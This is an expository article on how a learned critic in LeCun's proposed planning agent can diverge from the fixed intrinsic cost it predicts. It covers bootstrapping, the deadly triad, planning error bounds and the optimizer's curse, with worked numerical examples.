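# How learned critics diverge from the fixed intrinsic costs they are trained to predict

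## The fixed intrinsic cost and the critic that learns to predict it

Some designs for artificial agents include two measures of how badly things are going for the agent. The *intrinsic cost* is a function that scores how bad a state is at that moment. The designers write it, and training doesn't change it. The *critic* is a model trained to predict how much intrinsic cost is still to come. The agent plans by simulating where its actions would lead and choosing the ones with the lowest predicted cost. It can simulate only a limited number of steps ahead and relies on the critic to estimate the cost after that, so a critic that predicts badly can lead it into states with a very high intrinsic cost.

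Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an agent of this kind in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper posted on OpenReview. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) had first outlined it four months earlier. Others had already formulated almost all of the agent's parts, so LeCun claims little novelty for them and proposes a way to combine them.

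### The parts of the agent

The agent's *perception* module estimates the state of the world from sensor readings. Its *actor* proposes actions, and its *world model* predicts the states that would follow. A short-term memory records states along with their costs. A *configurator* adjusts all the other modules to the task at hand. LeCun calls it the most mysterious part of the design and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals. The *cost module* computes a single number for each state by adding the intrinsic cost and the critic's prediction. LeCun calls this number energy and explains it as the agent's discomfort.

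To choose an action deliberately, the actor proposes a sequence of actions. The world model simulates the resulting states, the cost module scores them, and the actor revises the sequence repeatedly until the total cost is low. The agent then carries out only the first action or the first few, observes the world again and makes a new plan. Control engineers have long used this procedure, which they call model-predictive control. The part that searches for a low-cost sequence is the *planner*. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, so that the planner can calculate how a small change in any action would affect the predicted cost and adjust the actions to reduce it.

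Planning this way is slow, so LeCun has the agent train a *policy*, a rule that maps a state directly to an action, to copy what the planner found. The agent can then act without simulating anything. Mistakes in the critic can therefore spread to the policy, because any bad plan they cause becomes a training example for it.

LeCun places the agent's basic drives in the intrinsic cost. For a robot, this cost might rise with excessive force on the joints, dangerous heat or a low battery, and fall when the robot stands upright, meets a new situation or receives praise from people. The outline from Meta AI also lists violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints.

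Neither learning nor external modification may change these drives. LeCun writes that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent "a kind of behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors", but he does not develop the argument further. He most likely means that an agent that minimises a cost, and can retrain whatever computes it, could lower the cost without changing anything in the world.

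The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of immutable terms, IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …, but the configurator sets the weights. Training cannot change the battery term, for example, but the term would have almost no effect if its weight were near zero. LeCun warns that complex modulation of the intrinsic cost could make the basic drives, including safety guardrails, hard to control, and he would rather keep flexible adjustment for the critic. A critic that learned under one set of weights will also be out of date under another, even though the terms themselves have not changed.

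### How the critic learns

While the agent plans and acts, the memory stores triplets of a time, the state at that time, and the intrinsic cost of that state. In training, the critic retrieves a past state and the intrinsic cost stored for a later time, then adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared difference between that cost and its prediction. This simple version predicts the cost at only one later time, but LeCun mentions in passing that "more complex schemes" could predict a discounted sum of all future costs. Meta AI's outline had listed the precise training of the critic among the things still to be defined.

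The memory can hold simulated states as well as real ones. This reduces how much real experience the agent needs, but it also means the critic can learn from costs that never occurred, in futures the world model predicted incorrectly.

The critic has other jobs besides prediction. LeCun also wants the configurator to use it to set subgoals, and he would add objectives that the agent infers from watching an expert as further components of the critic. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) describes changes in the critic as a model of the influence of culture, norms and other people. A critic with these jobs departs from the intrinsic cost by design, and such departures should be distinguished from prediction errors.

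### The quantity that the critic should predict

Write c₀ for the intrinsic cost of the agent's present state, c₁ for the cost one step later, and so on. The *true future cost* of a state s is

V(s) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

Here E is the average over random outcomes, and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, call V a value function. V depends on how the agent behaves from then on, so the same state has a higher future cost for a clumsy agent than for a skilled one. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) therefore includes the policy in its definition of V.

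The *divergence* is the critic's prediction minus the true future cost. A negative divergence is an optimistic error, meaning that the critic predicts a lower cost than the true one.

An agent could learn V by waiting for all the costs to come in and adding them up. Many methods instead use the fact that the true future cost of s equals the current cost plus, on average, γ times the true future cost of the next state s′. They train the prediction for s towards the one-step target c + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the critic's own current prediction. Researchers call this *bootstrapping*.

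For example, a robot might drive from place A to place B and then to its charging dock, where it stays. The intrinsic cost is 1 at A, 1 at B and 0 at the dock, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From B, only the cost at B remains, so V(B) = 1. From A, V(A) = 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. If the critic predicts 0.4 for B, the one-step target for A becomes 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.36, and training pulls the prediction for A towards 1.36.

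| State | Intrinsic cost there | True future cost | Critic's prediction | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.9 | 1.36 (once trained to the target) | −0.54 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Dock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction for A is wrong even though the robot measured its cost at A correctly, because the prediction includes nine tenths of the error at B. Mathematical error bounds address how far such errors can grow across many states. In LeCun's simple scheme, a critic trained to predict the cost one step later would predict 1 for A. A critic trained to predict the cost two steps later would predict 0, because by then the robot is at its dock. Neither figure is the true future cost, but the error at B would affect neither, since the critic learns from stored costs and not from its own predictions.

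Most of the experimental literature uses rewards instead of costs. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed, so maximising reward is the same as minimising cost. In terms of reward, B is worth −1 to the robot, and a prediction of −0.4 is too high. Overestimation in those papers is therefore the same optimistic error as underestimating cost.

### How the planner uses the prediction

The *lookahead horizon*, H, is the number of steps that the planner simulates before it relies on the critic. A plan's score is

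c₀ + γc₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹c_{H−1} + γᴴV(s_H)

which is to say the intrinsic costs of the simulated states, followed by the critic's value of the last state.

Suppose the robot can also get home from A through C, where it incurs a cost of 0.7 that the critic predicts correctly. The true cost of the route through C is 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.63, compared with 1.9 through B. A planner that looks one step ahead relies on the critic's estimate at B, which gives that route a score of 1.36, so it sends the robot through B. A planner that looks two steps ahead simulates the cost at B directly, gets 1.9 and chooses C. The one-step planner is misled by the difference in the critic's error between the two plans. An equal error at B and C would have lowered both scores by the same amount and left C as the better choice.

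Lengthening the horizon has drawbacks because the world model must stay accurate for longer and every simulated step takes computation. LeCun says one purpose of the critic is to limit use of the world model.

His own formula for a plan's score differs from the one above because it sums the intrinsic cost and the critic's output over every simulated step. If the critic predicts the whole discounted future cost, this sum counts a late cost again at each earlier step, so the formula is better suited to critic terms that represent subgoals. Planners in reinforcement learning usually avoid this double counting by applying the critic only to the last state.

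### A wrong prediction and a wrong cost

An agent of this kind can go wrong in two ways that look alike from outside. The first is that the fixed cost omits something the owners care about. For example, they may want the robot to keep out of a corridor where people walk, but the cost they wrote has no penalty for being there. If the lowest-cost route home runs through the corridor, a robot with a flawless critic will take it. The second is that the critic predicts the cost incorrectly, as it did on the trip through B. The fixed cost favoured C, and the robot went through B only because the critic had predicted a cost of 0.4 for B.

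Logging the intrinsic costs the robot actually incurs, over enough trips to average out luck, can distinguish these failures. If the costs are higher than the critic predicted, the critic is wrong. If they match the predictions and the owners are still unhappy, the problem is the cost itself. More accurate prediction fixes only a bad critic, and it can make the effects of a bad cost worse because the robot then minimizes that cost more efficiently. Divergence measures only the critic's error, so it is zero when the critic perfectly predicts a badly written cost.

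Making the intrinsic cost immutable keeps its definition constant, apart from the weights, but does not ensure that it is the right quantity or that the critic predicts it well. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has gone further and argued that in LeCun's design the critic ends up governing behaviour.

### How much of the design exists

By late 2026 researchers had built far more of LeCun's world model than of his cost module. He favours a kind of world model called the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called an embedding. A predictor then learns to forecast the next embedding from the current one and the action, without forecasting every pixel. Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, count V-JEPA 2, DINO-WM, PLDM and LeWorldModel among the existing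 systems.

A planner using such a model usually receives an embedding of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted end point lies close to it, without a critic or hard-wired drives. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) illustrates the method with a robot arm. Arnez and Gomez-Villa report a comparison by Terver and colleagues in which the strongest planner scored plans by the straight-line distance between the last state and the goal. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) adds a second term to the goal distance but still fits no value function.

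But the distance between embeddings can be a poor estimate of the cost of reaching a goal. Two points on opposite sides of a wall may have similar embeddings even if the only door is far away. In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, Destrade, Bounou, LeCun and colleagues (2026) note that this distance can have many local minima, where every small change to the plan looks worse even though the goal is still out of reach. They therefore trained the encoder so that the distance between embeddings approximates a value function. Their fixed cost is 1 for every step the agent spends away from its goal g, like the robot's costs at A and B. They write this cost as a reward of −1, so the one-step target before arrival is −1 + γV(s′, g).

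Planning improved on simple navigation tasks, but Destrade and colleagues call their learned value functions inaccurate and expect them to be least accurate for distant goals. Training included few such cases. Discounting also flattens the value function far from the goal, so noise hides the small differences in value. With the robot's γ of 0.9, being two steps from the dock instead of one adds 0.9 to the future cost, while being 51 steps away instead of 50 adds about 0.005.

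Other groups have tried different learned costs. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) derives a cost from the time between states in recorded demonstrations. *Traj-LeWM* (2026) combines a learned score for whole simulated trajectories with the distance to the goal. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* trains separate networks for reward and value. None of these planners follows LeCun's 2022 description of combining hard-wired drives with a critic that learns from the agent's own record of the costs those drives produced.

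*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun has left Meta to build world models at a start-up, AMI. AMI's co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still researching and building, and disclosed no product plans or timetable, according to *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, a summary of a TechCrunch report in the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

### Reinforcement learning as the nearest evidence

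Nobody has published tests of the full design, so the closest systems with a long experimental record are reinforcement-learning agents with a fixed reward and a learned value function. Designers set the reward function before training, the agent's learning does not change it, and the value function learns to predict discounted future rewards. LeCun compares the training of his critic to that in A2C, an algorithm in which a critic guides the training of a policy. TD-MPC is even closer to his design because it also plans. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) describes TD-MPC as learning an encoder, a model of how embeddings change with actions, a policy and an ensemble of value functions.

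The comparison is inexact because LeCun's agent computes its own cost. In most reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward, and the agent sees only the rewards it has received. LeCun's agent contains the cost function and can apply it to any state it simulates, so it need not act in reality to find out what a future would cost. Dawid and LeCun identify this as a difference from reinforcement learning. TD-MPC has to learn a reward model to evaluate simulated states, and that model can also be wrong. Some failures of such planners may therefore come from a mislearned reward, which LeCun's agent would avoid. It would still get a wrong answer if it applied a correct cost function to a wrongly predicted state. Its advantage ends at the lookahead horizon, beyond which both kinds of agent depend on a trained predictor.

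Many reinforcement-learning agents also have no planner. They act on a policy trained to score well with the critic, so the critic's errors affect behaviour through training instead of search. The reward in a typical experiment is a single task score, whereas LeCun's critic would have to track many drives whose weights change from task to task, and also handle subgoals. In this respect the experiments probably understate the difficulty, because their critics make errors even when predicting one fixed quantity in a simulated world.

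## How a critic's errors arise and spread: what the mathematics shows

A critic can be wrong because it had too little training data, because no setting of its parameters fits the true future cost, because it was trained on its own inaccurate predictions, or because the quantity it predicts has changed since training. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out how large these errors can grow and how much extra cost an agent can incur by acting on them. Most results describe worst cases, and some of the bounds are too loose to rule anything out.

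### Where the errors come from

The simplest cause of error is too little data. Suppose that each time a robot passes through a doorway, it has a 90% chance of incurring no cost and a 10% chance of an accident with a cost of 10, so the true average cost is 1. If a critic is trained on five passages, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none includes an accident, and the critic will then predict a cost of 0. With 20 passages, the chance is still 12%. When large costs are rare, most critics trained on little data therefore underestimate the average cost, while those with an early accident in their data overestimate it.

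More data won't fix a critic that is too simple to represent the true costs. For example, if three places in a row have true future costs of 0, 1 and 0, and the critic can only fit a straight line to them, the line with the smallest squared error is flat at ⅓. The critic will therefore always underestimate the middle cost and overestimate the other two.

Bootstrapping carries errors from later states to earlier ones, as from B to A on the robot's trip home. An error e reaches a state k steps earlier as γᵏe, so with γ = 0.99, 61% of it remains after 50 steps. The states along the way add their own errors. If each adds 0.01 in the same direction, the total approaches 0.01/(1 − γ) = 1 as the route gets longer. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on agents that plan with a learned critic, measures the critic's error at the start of each run because errors from later states accumulate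 there.

The true future cost also changes whenever the agent changes its behaviour. A critic that learned while the robot drove home through B would correctly predict 1.9 for A. Once the robot switches to the route through C, the true cost from A is 1.63, so the same prediction is 0.27 too high. The critic learned correctly, but from records of the old route.

### A fixed cost whose input changes

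In LeCun's design, the intrinsic cost and the critic both take as input the perception module's description of the state. If that module keeps learning, its description of the same situation can change, and the immutable cost function then returns a different number for that situation.

Suppose one number z in the embedding represents battery charge, and the designers defined the cost as 1 − z. At half charge, z and the cost are both 0.5. If further training happens to rescale the embedding so that half charge gives z = 0.25, the cost at half charge rises to 0.75, although the cost function is unchanged. The critic's predictions also change because its input has changed, and the costs stored in its memory no longer match those the cost module would now compute. Retraining the critic could reduce the divergence to zero, but the cost would still not mean what its designers intended.

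The representation in TD-MPC2, the successor to TD-MPC, moves in this way. Lin and colleagues describe a single training objective that adjusts the encoder, world model, reward model and critic together. TD-MPC2 doesn't test LeCun's case, though, because its learned reward model can adjust as the embedding shifts, and a hard-wired cost can't. Designers could connect the cost directly to the battery sensor, but a simulated future has no sensor readings, so the planner would still need some learned translation from embeddings to battery charge. They could also freeze the encoder before writing the cost, but then perception would never improve.

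### How predictions can grow without limit

A critic's error can grow without limit, despite being multiplied by γ at every step back, when three common features of learning occur together. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, named this combination the *deadly triad*. The first feature is bootstrapping. The second is *function approximation*, which here means that the critic uses the same parameters for many states, as every neural network does. The third is *off-policy* data, a mix of states and actions that differs from the mix the policy being evaluated would produce.

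*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) explains how function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training interact. When states share parameters, updating the value of one state can wrongly change the value of the state that supplied its target. Off-policy training may then use that second value often but rarely correct it.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows this with an example that has only two states. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads back to itself, and γ is 0.99. Every cost is 0, so the true future cost is 0 in both states. The critic has a single parameter w and predicts w for state 1 and 2w for state 2, so it would be exactly right with w = 0.

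If w starts at 1 and the critic trains only on state 1, the one-step target is 0 + 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, which is higher than the prediction w. With a step size of 0.1, each update moves w a tenth of the way towards the target, which multiplies w by 1.098.

| Update at state 1 | Prediction for state 1 (w) | Target (1.98w) | Gap | w after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.000 | 1.980 | 0.980 | 1.098 |
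| Second | 1.098 | 2.174 | 1.076 | 1.206 |
| Third | 1.206 | 2.387 | 1.181 | 1.324 |
| Fourth | 1.324 | 2.621 | 1.297 | 1.453 |

Every update raises the target by more than it raises the prediction, so the gap widens. After 50 updates w is about 107. Had w started at −1, it would have reached about −107, an optimistic error that keeps growing even though the true cost is always zero. Chance doesn't cause these errors, since the example contains no randomness. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) notes more generally that off-policy learning can misbehave even without noise.

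According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, the underlying problem is that bootstrapping methods typically don't minimise any fixed objective. They build their targets from their own estimates, which can create a self-reinforcing loop.

LeCun's agent would have two of the three ingredients: a neural network as its critic and a memory that mixes old experience with simulated states. His simple training scheme doesn't bootstrap, so the loop can't start. A scheme for predicting all future costs might well bootstrap, as most critics in reinforcement learning do.

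### What happens without one of the three

Without bootstrapping, the critic in the example would learn from the observed total cost, which is 0. Each update at state 1 would multiply w by 0.9, leaving it at about 0.005 after 50 updates. Training becomes ordinary curve fitting with fixed targets, so a linear critic (one whose prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features) converges to the best fit on its data if the steps are small enough. A neural network could still settle on a poor fit. The observed totals must also come from the policy the critic is meant to evaluate, or the critic will learn the cost of a different policy.

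Without function approximation, the critic would keep a separate entry for each state in a table. Training on state 1 alone would move its entry from 1 towards 1.98 and no further, because the entry for state 2 would stay at 2. Once training included state 2, both entries would fall to 0. Tables converge in general as long as every state keeps getting updates and the step sizes shrink suitably, but no table could hold all the states a robot might encounter.

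Without off-policy data, the agent would train on each state as often as it visits it. In the example, it passes through state 1 once and then stays in state 2. The update at state 1 raises w to 1.098. Each update at state 2 then multiplies w by 0.996, so after a thousand of them w is about 0.02. It takes 24 updates at state 2 to undo one at state 1, so w would grow if the agent trained on both states equally often.

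Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved in the 1990s that a linear critic converges with probability 1 when it learns in this way about a fixed policy, given suitable step sizes. Their result covers a family of methods with a setting λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the critic uses one-step targets, and at λ = 1 it uses the full observed cost. The final error is at most

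(1 − λγ)/(1 − γ)

times the smallest error that any critic of that form could have. With γ = 0.99 the factor is 100 for one-step targets, about 11 for λ = 0.9, and 1 for no bootstrapping at all. In return, smaller values of λ have often made learning faster in practice.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also showed that for any mix of states other than the one the agent itself would visit, one-step training diverges in some world with some linear critic. They constructed a nonlinear critic that diverges even on the agent's own data, although they called it somewhat contrived and left open whether ordinary neural networks could do the same. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) also cites a case of on-policy divergence. The guarantee also applies only to a fixed policy. If the agent keeps changing its policy to suit the critic, the predictions can oscillate indefinitely, even when the critic is linear.

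Off-policy data is hard to avoid for agents that plan. The planner chooses the actions and so generates the data, while the critic in many such systems evaluates a separate policy network. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) calls this mismatch "actor divergence". Lin and colleagues illustrate it with a small graph in which the critic overrates one end state. A planner that starts on the left searches far enough ahead to avoid that state, so it never gathers the experience that would correct the error. The same error misleads the planner when it starts on the right.

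Researchers have proposed several repairs, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* notes that most of them had not been extended to nonlinear critics or widely adopted. Practitioners usually weaken the triad's three ingredients instead. Hanna, in lecture slides at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, treats all three as matters of degree. Including several real costs in the target before the critic's estimate reduces bootstrapping, larger networks distinguish better between states, and choosing samples from memory differently makes the data less off-policy. None of these changes guarantees convergence, so experiments have to measure how often deep networks diverge.

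### What acting on a wrong critic can cost

Suppose training has ended and the critic's prediction is always within ε of V*, the future cost under the best policy. The agent looks one step ahead with a perfect world model and picks the action with the lowest score. How much more cost can it incur than the best policy?

At worst the critic rates the state it chooses ε too cheap and the best alternative ε too expensive. Both states lie one step ahead, so a single choice can lose 2γε. The agent may make a similar mistake at the next step, and that loss counts γ times as much. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) includes a short proof along these lines. If L is the largest total loss, then L ≤ 2γε + γL, which gives

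L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is 198. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) notes that an agent loses this much in some worlds.

When the agent simulates H steps, the critic's error counts γᴴ times as much. One plan can therefore lose at most 2γᴴε. If the agent carries out the whole plan before making another, the next such loss comes H steps later, so L ≤ 2γᴴε + γᴴL, and

L ≤ 2γᴴε/(1 − γᴴ)

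For H = 10 this is about 19, roughly a tenth of the one-step figure. Most of the improvement comes from the denominator, because the agent uses the critic a tenth as often. The discount itself reduces the figure only slightly, since 0.99¹⁰ is 0.90.

*Plan Online, Learn Offline* applies this formula to an agent that carries out only the first action of each plan and then plans again, as LeCun's agent may also do. The formula is too optimistic for such an agent. Let γ = 0.9 and H = 2, and suppose a robot at S can roll to P and then to Q, where it can stay, all at zero cost. A reset button, available anywhere, returns the robot to S at a cost of 1.61. The best policy incurs no cost, so V* is 0 everywhere. The critic predicts 1 at S, −1 at P and 1 at Q, so ε = 1.

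From S, rolling twice scores 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. Resetting and then rolling once scores 1.61 − 0.81 = 0.80, so the robot chooses the lower score and resets. This returns it to S, where it makes the same plan and resets again, so it never takes the roll that would bring it to the place it was trying to reach. Its total loss is 1.61/(1 − 0.9) = 16.1, which exceeds the formula's limit of 8.5. A robot that carried out both actions before planning again would lose 8.47, just inside the limit.

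The bound for constant replanning is 2γᴴε/(1 − γ), because the agent can lose 2γᴴε at every step. The two bounds compare as follows for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1.

| Lookahead horizon H | Whole plan carried out, 2γᴴε/(1 − γᴴ) | New plan after every action, 2γᴴε/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 198 |
| 10 | 19 | 181 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 73 |

Frequent replanning is still sensible in an uncertain world because it lets the agent respond to surprises. But lookahead gives an agent that replans often much weaker worst-case protection against a bad critic than the published formula implies.

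### Errors in the world model

The bounds so far assume that the agent predicts the consequences of its actions perfectly. Sikchi and colleagues add two more sources of loss. One is ε_p, the amount by which the planner misses the best plan. The other is ε_m, the largest difference between the probabilities that the world model and the real world give to any set of next states. In terms of cost, their bound is

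L ≤ 2/(1 − γᴴ) × [C + ε_p/2 + γᴴε]

C = c_max ε_m Σ tγᵗ + γᴴH ε_m V_max

where the sum runs from t = 0 to H − 1, c_max is the highest cost of a single step and V_max the highest value the critic can give. After t steps the simulated future may have drifted from the real one by as much as tε_m. The first part of C covers wrong costs along the way, and the second covers the critic's being applied to the wrong final state.

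With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1, V_max = 100 and a model error of 0.01, C is 0.99 for one step and 9.47 for ten. The final state accounts for 9.04 of the 9.47, so the main danger of a long simulation here is that the agent uses the critic to evaluate a state it won't reach, rather than that it adds up the wrong costs.

After multiplication by 2/(1 − γᴴ), the model contributes 198 to the bound at both horizons, because an agent that carries out whole plans makes ten times the error at the longer horizon, but a tenth as often. As before, this denominator applies only to agents that carry out whole plans. If an agent replans after every action, a longer horizon doesn't make its errors less frequent, and the model's contribution to the bound grows almost tenfold.

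A longer planning horizon therefore helps when the critic is weaker than the world model, but can hurt in the opposite case. Sikchi and colleagues expect the critic to be weaker when data are scarce. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* reports a small practical test with an exact model. The researchers trained a critic on a simulated humanoid, then changed the size of the humanoid's head, which made the critic's predictions less accurate. Planning further ahead partly compensated for this.

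*Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also allows for an error of up to α in the cost function itself, which adds as much as α(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) to the error in a plan's score, or 9.6α over ten steps. LeCun's agent would avoid this added error because its cost is hard-wired, which makes α zero as long as the cost's input keeps its meaning.

### When the policy is still improving

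All these bounds measure the critic's error relative to V*. During learning, though, the critic usually estimates the future cost of the current policy, so it can estimate a poor policy's cost perfectly and still be far from V*.

Theorem 3.1 of Lin and colleagues deals with this case. The agent alternates between estimating the value of its current policy and improving the policy, a procedure called policy iteration. Their ε_k is the critic's largest error in round k, measured against the value of the policy in that round. In the long run the planner's loss is at most

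2/(1 − γᴴ) × [C + ε_p/2 + γᴴ(1 + γ²)/(1 − γ)² × ε_k]

The extra factor comes from adding two distances. An older result bounds the distance between the policy's own value and V* by 2γ/(1 − γ)² × ε_k, and the critic may be another ε_k away from the policy's value, for a total of (1 + γ²)/(1 − γ)² × ε_k. With γ = 0.99 this is 19,801 times ε_k, so for ε_k = 1 and H = 10 the critic's term alone is about 375,000. The corresponding figure of 19 is smaller because it assumes a critic already within 1 of V*. The theorem also has 1 − γᴴ in the denominator although the planner replans at every step, so even a bound this large lacks a sound proof for that planner.

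A second theorem in the same paper gives an upper bound on the gap in performance between the planner and the policy that the critic evaluates. The bound includes the previous round's gap multiplied by (1 + γᴴ)/(1 − γᴴ), which is about 66 for γ = 0.99 and H = 3. An upper bound can allow a large gap without showing that one will occur, so Lin and colleagues' conclusion that one can always expect a relatively large gap doesn't follow from the theorem. They call the bound quite loose themselves, and their experiments are better evidence of the problem.

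A critic's errors don't have to keep growing from one round to the next. *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives a bound of the form "new error ≤ β × old error + τ" for a linear critic. If β is 0.5 and τ is 1, the bound approaches 2 over many rounds, but if β is above 1, it grows without limit. Longer lookahead and more training in each round both reduce β, so enough of both can keep the error bounded.

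### What the bounds leave out

If an agent's cost per step lies between 0 and 1, its total discounted cost can't exceed 100 when γ = 0.99. A bound of 198, 181 or 375,000 on its loss therefore adds no information. Real losses may be far smaller than these bounds. In linear-quadratic control, where the world responds linearly and costs are quadratic, *Performance Bounds of Model Predictive Control* (2022) gives a bound that depends on the square of the critic's error, so halving the error near the optimum cuts the bound to a quarter.

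The bounds also depend on the size of the critic's error, while the agent's choice depends only on how the critic ranks the options. Suppose the true future cost is 3 for going left and 5 for going right.

| | Left | Right | Largest error | Choice | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True future cost | 3 | 5 | – | Left | 0 |
| First critic | 103 | 105 | 100 | Left | 0 |
| Second critic | 4.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 | Right | 2 |

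The first critic's errors are very large but do no harm, while the second critic is off by only 1.1 and leads the agent to the wrong choice. If the error is the same everywhere, it doesn't change the agent's choice between plans of equal length, as with B and C earlier, so ε in the bounds could be half the difference between the critic's highest and lowest errors. A constant error does matter, however, if some plans end in a final state whose cost the agent already knows, or if the agent calls for help whenever the predicted cost passes a threshold.

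The most serious gap is that the bounds take ε as given. ε is the critic's largest error over all states, including those the agent has never visited, and nobody can measure it without knowing V*. Training reduces the average error over the states in the data, which can be small even when ε is large. A critic that is wrong by 100 in one of a million equally common states, and right everywhere else, has a root-mean-square error of only 0.1, but its ε is 100. A planner searching for low-cost futures may find that state.

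## Why choosing the best-looking plan selects the critic's mistakes

A critic can mislead a planner even if its errors are small and average out to zero. Suppose that every plan a robot could choose has a true future cost of 10, and that the critic's prediction for each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A plan picked at random has a predicted cost of 10 on average. But the planner picks the plan with the lowest prediction, which is about 8.5 on average with 10 plans, 7.5 with 100 and 6.8 with 1,000. The chosen plan still has a true cost of 10, so the whole difference comes from the critic underestimating that cost.

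With N plans, the average difference is σM_N, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and M_N is the average of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. M_N never exceeds √(2 ln N), a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) restates. The difference is therefore proportional to σ but grows slowly with the number of plans, rising by less than a third from 100 plans to 1,000.

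Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, the term comes from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), which showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even if each option's estimate is unbiased, or right on average. An option is more likely to be chosen when its estimate is too high, so the chosen option's estimate is too high on average.

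### How the bias enters the critic's training

Bootstrapping can build the bias into the critic itself, whereas in the planning example the critic stays unbiased. *Q-learning*, a standard reinforcement learning method, keeps a prediction for every action in every state. When the predictions are of cost, the best one is the lowest, so the training target is c plus γ times the lowest prediction among the actions available in the next state.

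Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the resulting error. They assumed that all n actions in the next state have the same true value and that the critic's errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −ε and ε. On average, n random points divide that interval into n + 1 equal gaps of length 2ε/(n + 1). The lowest error therefore averages −ε + 2ε/(n + 1), or −ε(n − 1)/(n + 1). The target multiplies this by γ, so it is too low by

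γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

With five actions, ε = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, the bias is 0.18. The critic learns this biased target, and its prediction then becomes part of the target for the preceding state, where taking the minimum subtracts another 0.2. The bias there is 0.9 × (0.18 + 0.2) = 0.34. It grows to 0.49 one step further back and approaches 1.8 over a long route. With γ = 0.99, it would approach 19.8.

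This can reverse the agent's choices. Thrun and Schwartz considered an agent that receives a reward of 1 for entering a goal and nothing before that, so its predictions should fall with distance from the goal. With the same figures, entering the goal is worth 1, but the action one step earlier appears to be worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and the one before that 1.15. The agent therefore rates staying away from the goal above entering it. They expect this failure whenever γ exceeds 1/(1 + c), which is 0.83 here, where c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

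Those are worst-case figures, since the bias is largest when all actions are equally good and disappears when one is so much better than the rest that the error ranges don't overlap. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected the bias to cause more trouble in navigation, where many small movements lead to places of similar value, than in games with few good moves. They also acknowledged that real errors are rarely independent. Later experiments measured the bias in deep networks.

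LeCun's simple scheme avoids this form of the problem because it doesn't bootstrap, but his planner still takes a minimum when it chooses a plan. Agents that train a policy to lower the critic's prediction effectively take a minimum too, even if their formulas don't contain one.

### Choosing with one critic and scoring with another

In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt proposed a remedy that uses two sets of estimates with independent errors, one to pick the action and the other to supply its value. Because the second set's errors don't affect the choice, they don't tend to favour the chosen action.

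Suppose two actions have true costs of 10 and 11, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The lower of two estimates from a single critic averages 9.80, which is 0.20 below the true minimum. With the double estimator, the first critic selects the worse action 24% of the time, and the second critic's estimate for the selected action is correct on average. The double estimator therefore averages 0.76 × 10 + 0.24 × 11 = 10.24, which is 0.24 above the true minimum.

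So the double estimator can replace an optimistic error with a pessimistic one of about the same size. Its estimate is unbiased for the action that the first critic picks, but that action isn't always the best one. If both actions cost the same, the double estimator has no bias. The method also depends on the two critics being independent. If they learned from the same unrepresentative data, both may underestimate the same action, and then the second critic won't correct the first one's mistake.

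### When the plans really differ in cost

Real plans differ in cost, so a planner that compares more of them is more likely to find a good one. Suppose the true costs of 100 plans are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the critic's errors are independent of them. The apparent gain is the average plan's cost minus the chosen plan's predicted cost. The real gain uses the chosen plan's true cost instead.

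| Standard deviation of errors, σ | Apparent gain | Real gain | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 50% |
| 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 10% |

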